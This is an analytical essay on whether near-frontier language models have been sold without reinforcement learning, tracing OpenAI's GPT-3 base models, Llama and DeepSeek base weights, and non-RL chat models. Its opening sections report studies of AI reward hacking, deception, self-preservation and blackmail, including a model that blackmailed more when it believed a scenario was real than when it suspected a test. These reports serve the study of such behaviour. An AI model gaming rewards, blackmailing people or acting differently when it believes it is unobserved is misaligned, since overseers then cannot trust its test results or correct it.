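According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models get high visible scores while doing badly on hidden safety goals, even with no training on the tasks in question. The models had already been through their developers' ordinary post-training, so the result shows gaming without task-specific RL, but not without any RL. Directly optimising the visible reward reliably raised it, while performance on the hidden goals failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

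Misbehaviour can also appear during training stages that don't use RL, as it did when Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice and when Olmo 3 went through DPO.

### How artificial the scenarios are

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of 19 studies of worrying abilities and tendencies, including deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. No study got the top rating on the last criterion.

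Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports a risk but has significant gaps. For deception, they are unsure whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing a familiar pattern in response to an artificial prompt. That is also the main doubt about the blackmail scenarios. They stress that weak evidence doesn't mean the danger is small. Their review covers models released up to the middle of 2025.

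Artificial tests can understate misbehaviour too. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it believed the situation was real than when it suspected a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in the models' written reasoning and found very few, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Researchers often study a model's motives by reading its reasoning, which makes thinking and non-thinking models hard to compare. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the written reasoning. A model that answers without a thinking block may leave no such record even if it behaves in the same way, so testers who rely on written reasoning would find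 less evidence of deliberate cheating in the non-thinking mode. Counting actions, such as invalid sales, avoids this problem.

Safe behaviour is also hard to interpret. A model may follow a rule because it didn't notice a chance to break it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found cases in which models seemed to behave safely because they had misunderstood the task.

### Working backwards from behaviour to training

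Even a reliable effect of RL wouldn't let a tester work out a model's training from its behaviour. Suppose reasoning RL raised the rate of gaming from 6% to 10% in one family of models and from 20% to 30% in another. A tester who measured 15% in an unfamiliar model couldn't tell whether it had been through RL, because that rate is higher than the first family's rate with RL and lower than the second family's rate without it. Real differences between developers can be large. Among the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, Grok 4 gamed most often and the Claude models least, although developers had used RL on all the models.

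Good behaviour doesn't show that a model had no RL, either. A fast model that never blackmails anyone may have had no RL, or its developer may have used RL to discourage blackmail. Uuk and colleagues also describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an unintended goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. Two models with different goals could therefore pass the same tests. Behaviour alone can't establish a model's training history, so someone looking for a predictor-only model would have to get that history from the developer.

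The missing comparison that would help most is a set of misbehaviour tests on every checkpoint of one hybrid model, with thinking on and off. If m(s, t) is the rate of misbehaviour after stage s with thinking set to t, the effect of RL on the non-thinking mode is

m(RL, off) − m(DPO, off).

Suppose the rates were 10% with thinking off and 12% with it on before RL, and 14% and 24% afterwards. RL would have added 4 points to the non-thinking mode and 12 to the thinking mode. A tester with only the finished model would find a 10-point gap between the modes and couldn't tell that 2 of those points existed before RL.

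The comparison would be stronger if it included a second copy of the DPO checkpoint trained further by imitation instead of RL. Without it, the change could be an effect of further training in general, not of RL in particular. The researchers would also need to report how well each checkpoint could do the tasks honestly, so that readers don't mistake an increase in ability for a greater willingness to cheat. For base models, they would need to rewrite the scenarios as documents for the model to continue.

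Parts of this are already possible. Outsiders could add the Olmo 3 DPO checkpoint that the specification-gaming study left out, but they couldn't use Olmo to compare modes, because its thinking and non-thinking models have separate weights. Developers of closed models could make that comparison on their own hybrid models. Anthropic already tests several snapshots from a model's training for dangerous capabilities, but according to its card for Opus 5, the evaluations discussed there used the final snapshot unless specified otherwise. Even with all the checkpoints, the thinking leakage that Zhu and colleagues found in Qwen3 would complicate the results, because a model that has learned to reason in its ordinary answers is not a clean example of a non-thinking model.

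## Products that were offered without reinforcement learning

Tests of behaviour can't show whether a developer used RL, so the best candidates for a precedent are models whose developers have said how they trained them. Several companies have sold or released models that, by their own account, had no RL. Whether any of these is a precedent for a predictor-only model depends on three conditions:

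- None of the model's own training stages used RL.
- The model was close to the best of its day. People who worry about goal-directed models want a substitute for them, and a weak model can't be one.
- The company offered it as a supported product to customers who wanted its predictions, and not only as material for building something else.

### OpenAI's original GPT-3 models

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API that let customers send GPT-3 any text to continue. It offered four base models, in increasing order of size: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The largest, davinci, was among the most capable language models at the time.

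At the launch, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and accepted very few, including groups at the Middlebury Institute and the University of Washington. It prioritised research on fairness and representation. When it dropped the waiting list in 2021, OpenAI counted "tens of thousands of developers" on its platform, across all its models and not just the base ones. The company reviewed customers' apps before they went live and monitored them for misuse.

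OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which covers its retired models, lists the base model davinci at $20 per million tokens. OpenAI charged the same for text-davinci-003, a later model that it had trained with RLHF. Many customers wanted base models so that they could train them further. OpenAI charged $0.40 per million tokens for the base model ada and $1.60 for a version that the customer had fine-tuned.

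The API could also return the model's probabilities, which customers could use to make predictions. Suppose a customer sends a question about whether a bill will pass by June, followed by "Answer:", and the service returns log probabilities of −0.87 for "Yes" and −1.71 for "No". These correspond to probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.42 by the sum of the two gives a 70% chance of yes. But the model is predicting the next word in a document, so this is only indirectly a forecast about the bill. If people who write questions this way tend to support the bill, their optimism contributes to the 70%.

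OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire these models, and all four shut down on 4 January 2024. It had introduced a separate API for chat models in March 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* reports that chat already made up 97% of its API's GPT usage by the time of the announcement. The base models shared the remaining 3% with older instruction-following models. OpenAI said it was making the change because of its investment in chat and the need to use its computing capacity well, and that it had no plans to release new models publicly through the older API. It did not cite any danger or technical problem with base models.

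### Base models for researchers

OpenAI offered code-davinci-002, a base model from the GPT-3.5 generation, for completing computer code. Until GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it was probably the strongest base model that outsiders could use. OpenAI's record lists no price for it and gives two shutdown dates, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The model was evidently still available after the first date, because OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) reports a 15-minute outage on 2 June.

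Some people wanted the model for the text it produced. The forum post *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to use it through an intermediary. The post recommends a program called Loom, which generates several continuations of a text and arranges them in a tree so that the user can follow the promising branches. OpenAI was not the only seller of base models, as the post also names one that Cohere offered to the public.

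Access to the GPT-4 base model was much more restricted, and OpenAI never put it on general sale. A user of the company's forum reports in *Researcher Access Grant* that the application form for research grants listed "GPT-4 Base Access" as an option. In the LessWrong thread *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, the pseudonymous researcher janus describes using the model to think through questions about AI alignment. He generated four continuations of 100 tokens at a time and chose among them. He found the model far more intelligent than code-davinci-002, and when he wrote, he was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs.

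Those impressions are one person's, but they show why a base model makes an awkward adviser:

- The model imitated his voice and beliefs well. Someone who describes a plan and asks for advice may get back a fluent continuation of their own opinion.
- It usually guessed that the year was 2020 or 2021, which would matter a great deal for a forecast.
- It reacted badly to flaws in the prompt. After some incoherent text it would often complain about the gibberish and end the document.

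OpenAI's expert testers also found the GPT-4 base model hard to use effectively, so the company left it out of a comparison of GPT-4 versions, according to a footnote in the *GPT-4 System Card*.

OpenAI's current research programme doesn't replace these products. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 of credit to spend on publicly available models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that a larger scheme, announced in July, is aimed at mathematics and the sciences. That scheme doesn't give AI researchers the weights and training data that many of them have asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that keeping weights private helps to prevent misuse.

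### The replacement base models

OpenAI replaced the four GPT-3 models with two new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. It lists davinci-002 at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of davinci's price but the same as curie's, and babbage-002 at $0.40, the same as ada's. OpenAI rated the intelligence of both as "Low" and advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. By then GPT-4 was well ahead of both, so neither was ever near the frontier.

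These models served mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *davinci-002*, describes a model that is smaller and faster than its predecessor and used primarily for fine-tuning. Researchers also used these models, with little guidance. In *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, a researcher on OpenAI's forum asks for a code example after failing to find one. The reply warns that a base model will "continue and continue writing" because it hasn't been trained when to stop, so the program has to cut it off.

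OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for the two models in October 2024, which ended the main use that Microsoft described. In September 2025 it announced that both would shut down on 28 September 2026, along with other older models whose usage was declining. Its recommended replacements, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, belong to a line that OpenAI trains with RL to reason. In November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed either base model among its upcoming shutdowns. The list omits models that have already shut down, so this is consistent with the planned date but doesn't confirm it.

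### Base weights that anyone can download

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, in July 2024, and published the base model alongside the chat version. Any company with enough hardware can run the base model and sell access. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hosting companies. Its catalogue entry *Meta* listed the base model in March 2026 at $4 per million tokens for both input and output. In September OpenRouter still had an entry for the model, but with no price or hosting company, so it is unclear whether anyone could still buy access there. The entry cites strong results against leading closed models in human evaluations, but Meta ran those evaluations on the chat version, so they don't show how well the base model performs.

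The strongest recent case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which DeepSeek's model card lists as a download next to the finished V4-Pro. Both have 1.6 trillion weights. Most customers could not run the base model themselves, because at one byte per weight it takes up about 1.6 terabytes. That would fill 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for the text being processed.

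Someone looking for a company to host it would also have to read labels carefully. Fireworks, a hosting company, sells DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro and lists its "kind" as "Base model". The entry links to the post-trained model, so "base" there probably means that no customer has fine-tuned it. A buyer who took the label literally would get a model that had learned from RL-trained specialists, but believe it had been trained only to predict text.

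How close V4-Pro-Base is to the frontier depends on the task. DeepSeek put a few worked examples in most of the prompts it used to test its base models, so that they would continue with an answer in the same format. V4-Pro-Base scored 90.1 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 55.2 on a set of obscure factual questions, where the previous generation's base model scored 28.3. On MATH it scored 64.5. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, with a fiftieth as many weights and no thinking block, reached 93.4 on MATH after RL. The two developers tested in different ways, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a base model can now be close to the frontier in knowledge and still far behind it in working out answers.

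This makes the condition on capability harder to meet than it was in 2020, when developers had no large-scale RL on checkable tasks and the best base model was nearly as capable as the best model overall.

### Chat models without reinforcement learning

Some developers have made chat models from base models without running RL. The best-known examples are early models from the French company Mistral. Mistral said it made Mistral 7B Instruct, released in September 2023, by fine-tuning on public instruction datasets. It reported using SFT followed by DPO for the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, released that December. Mistral sold Mixtral through its own API and claimed that the model matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, though GPT-4 was clearly better.

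Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a hybrid model with only 3 billion weights, in July 2025. Its developers used SFT and then a variant of DPO. The model was far from the frontier, but it showed what an open recipe could do at a small size. Its users were mostly people who wanted to study it or run a model on their own computer.

Chat models nearer the frontier have been trained with methods more like RL. OpenAI, which sold text-davinci-002 in 2022 for $20 per million tokens, said it trained the model with SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Meta says in its Llama 3 paper that it chose SFT, DPO and rejection sampling over more complex RL algorithms. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and SFT trains the model to imitate it. Meta did six rounds of training, each with new answers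 from its latest models.

If a model answers a question well 30% of the time, the chance that ten attempts include at least one good answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the reward model reliably picks a good one, SFT on the chosen answers makes good answers more probable. The model is then learning from scores on its own answers, much as it would under RL. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct competed with the best closed models of 2024, but it counts as trained without RL only if one goes by the name of the algorithm and ignores what it does.

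The table applies the three conditions to each case.

| Model | No RL in its own training | Near the frontier of its day | A supported product for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3), 2020–2024 | Yes | Yes, until about 2022 | Partly: sold and supported as a general text tool |
| code-davinci-002 | Yes | Yes, until GPT-4 | No: meant for code, with no listed price |
| GPT-4 base | Yes | Yes | No: selected researchers only |
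| davinci-002 and babbage-002, 2023–2026 | Yes | No | Partly: sold, but mainly for fine-tuning |
| Llama 3.1 405B base | Yes | Close in 2024 | No: a download, rented out by hosts |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Yes | In knowledge, not in reasoning | No: a download |
| text-davinci-002 | Doubtful | Yes, in 2022 | No: sold to follow instructions |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Doubtful | Yes, in 2024 | No: a chat assistant |
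| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Yes, if DPO is not RL | No: behind GPT-4 | No: a chat assistant |
| SmolLM3 | Yes, if DPO is not RL | No | No: a chat assistant |

The original davinci comes closest to being a near-frontier product offered without reinforcement learning. Later models near the frontier have been closed to ordinary customers, come without support, or gone through something very like RL.

### Reinforcement learning in the training data

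The table leaves out lineage. Several of these models had no RL of their own but may have learned from RL-trained models.

For the older base models, the date of the training text is good evidence that it contained very little chatbot writing. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff for davinci-002, more than a year before it released ChatGPT, and the original GPT-3 models are older still. But Llama 3.1 405B has a cutoff of December 2023, by which time people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for a year.

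DeepSeek says it filtered batches of automatically generated and templated text out of V4's web data to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on other models' output. Such a filter would catch a site with thousands of near-identical pages, but it would probably miss a single chatbot answer pasted into a forum.

Even a small remainder would be a lot of text. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. If RL-trained models had written 1% of them (a hypothetical figure), that would be 330 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model imitated in its first round of SFT.

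But the effect can be weaker than that of SFT. A base model learns chatbot prose as one style among many and produces it when the context calls for it. For example, janus found that the GPT-4 base model often fell into the narrow, repetitive style of an RLHF-trained model when the prompt contained text from one. A user who wants a prediction unaffected by RL could avoid such prompts, but other text might trigger the same behaviour.

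Mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that uses carefully chosen data, is a more direct route. DeepSeek added "agentic data" in this phase to improve V4's coding. Developers usually get such data by recording a capable model as it carries out tasks with tools, as Olmo 3's developers did for part of their tool-use data. DeepSeek doesn't state the origin of its data in its report. If an earlier DeepSeek model produced it, V4-Pro-Base learned to imitate an RL-trained agent before post-training began, though DeepSeek would still be right to call it a base model.

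The chat models are harder to describe as free of reinforcement learning. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on reasoning written by RL-trained models, including DeepSeek-R1, before SFT began, and used answers from Qwen3 models in its preference data. Many of the public instruction datasets available to Mistral in 2023 contained answers written by OpenAI's chat models. Mistral didn't publish the data it used to train Mixtral Instruct, so nobody outside the company can check where that data came from.

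### Whether selling base models counts as a precedent

The best argument that a language model can be sold without reinforcement learning is that companies have done it. OpenAI sold base models for about six years, at first for the same price as its instruction-following models. It reviewed customers' applications, and gave a year's notice before shutting down the last two. It retired them for commercial reasons, which don't imply that a base model is impossible to serve or too dangerous to sell. A hosting company was still charging $4 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B base in March 2026. Fireworks already serves the finished V4-Pro, and a company like Fireworks could offer V4-Pro-Base, a stronger base model than OpenAI ever sold, without training anything. The base model would need more memory, because DeepSeek stores its weights in 8 bits each and many of the finished model's in 4.

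However, hardly anyone bought these models because they wanted a predictor. Customers built applications on them, fine-tuned them, or used them for writing and research. After OpenAI offered a chat model through its API, chat reached 97% of usage in four months. This is some evidence against demand for predictors, but it wasn't a fair test, because the chat models were better and easier to use, and OpenAI was steering customers towards them.

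Someone who wanted forecasts or advice would also have needed things that no seller provided. A forecaster needs to know whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A patient or an investor needs an answer to the question they asked, and the answer shouldn't change with how they punctuated it. The GPT-3 endpoint returned text and probabilities, so customers had to check the probabilities and get usable answers themselves.

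Despite the objections, base access is a precedent for selling a model without RL, so a company would be wrong to say that nobody could do so. But the objections are right that it isn't a precedent for a product that people rely on for predictions. The "instant" and "fast" tiers on sale in 2026 are not a precedent for either, because their developers have used RL on them, distilled them from RL-trained models, or not disclosed whether they did either.

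A company could probably close part of the gap without RL. It could add the answers to questions that have since been resolved and continue training on that text with the same loss used in pretraining. A model that gave "Yes" a 70% probability would incur a loss of 0.36 if the bill had passed and 1.20 if it had failed, so training would favour well-calibrated probabilities. The model would learn from what happened in the world, not from how people received its answers. The company would still have to turn those probabilities into advice ordinary customers could use, and if it did so through instruction training on answers written by today's chat models, the product would depend indirectly on RL.
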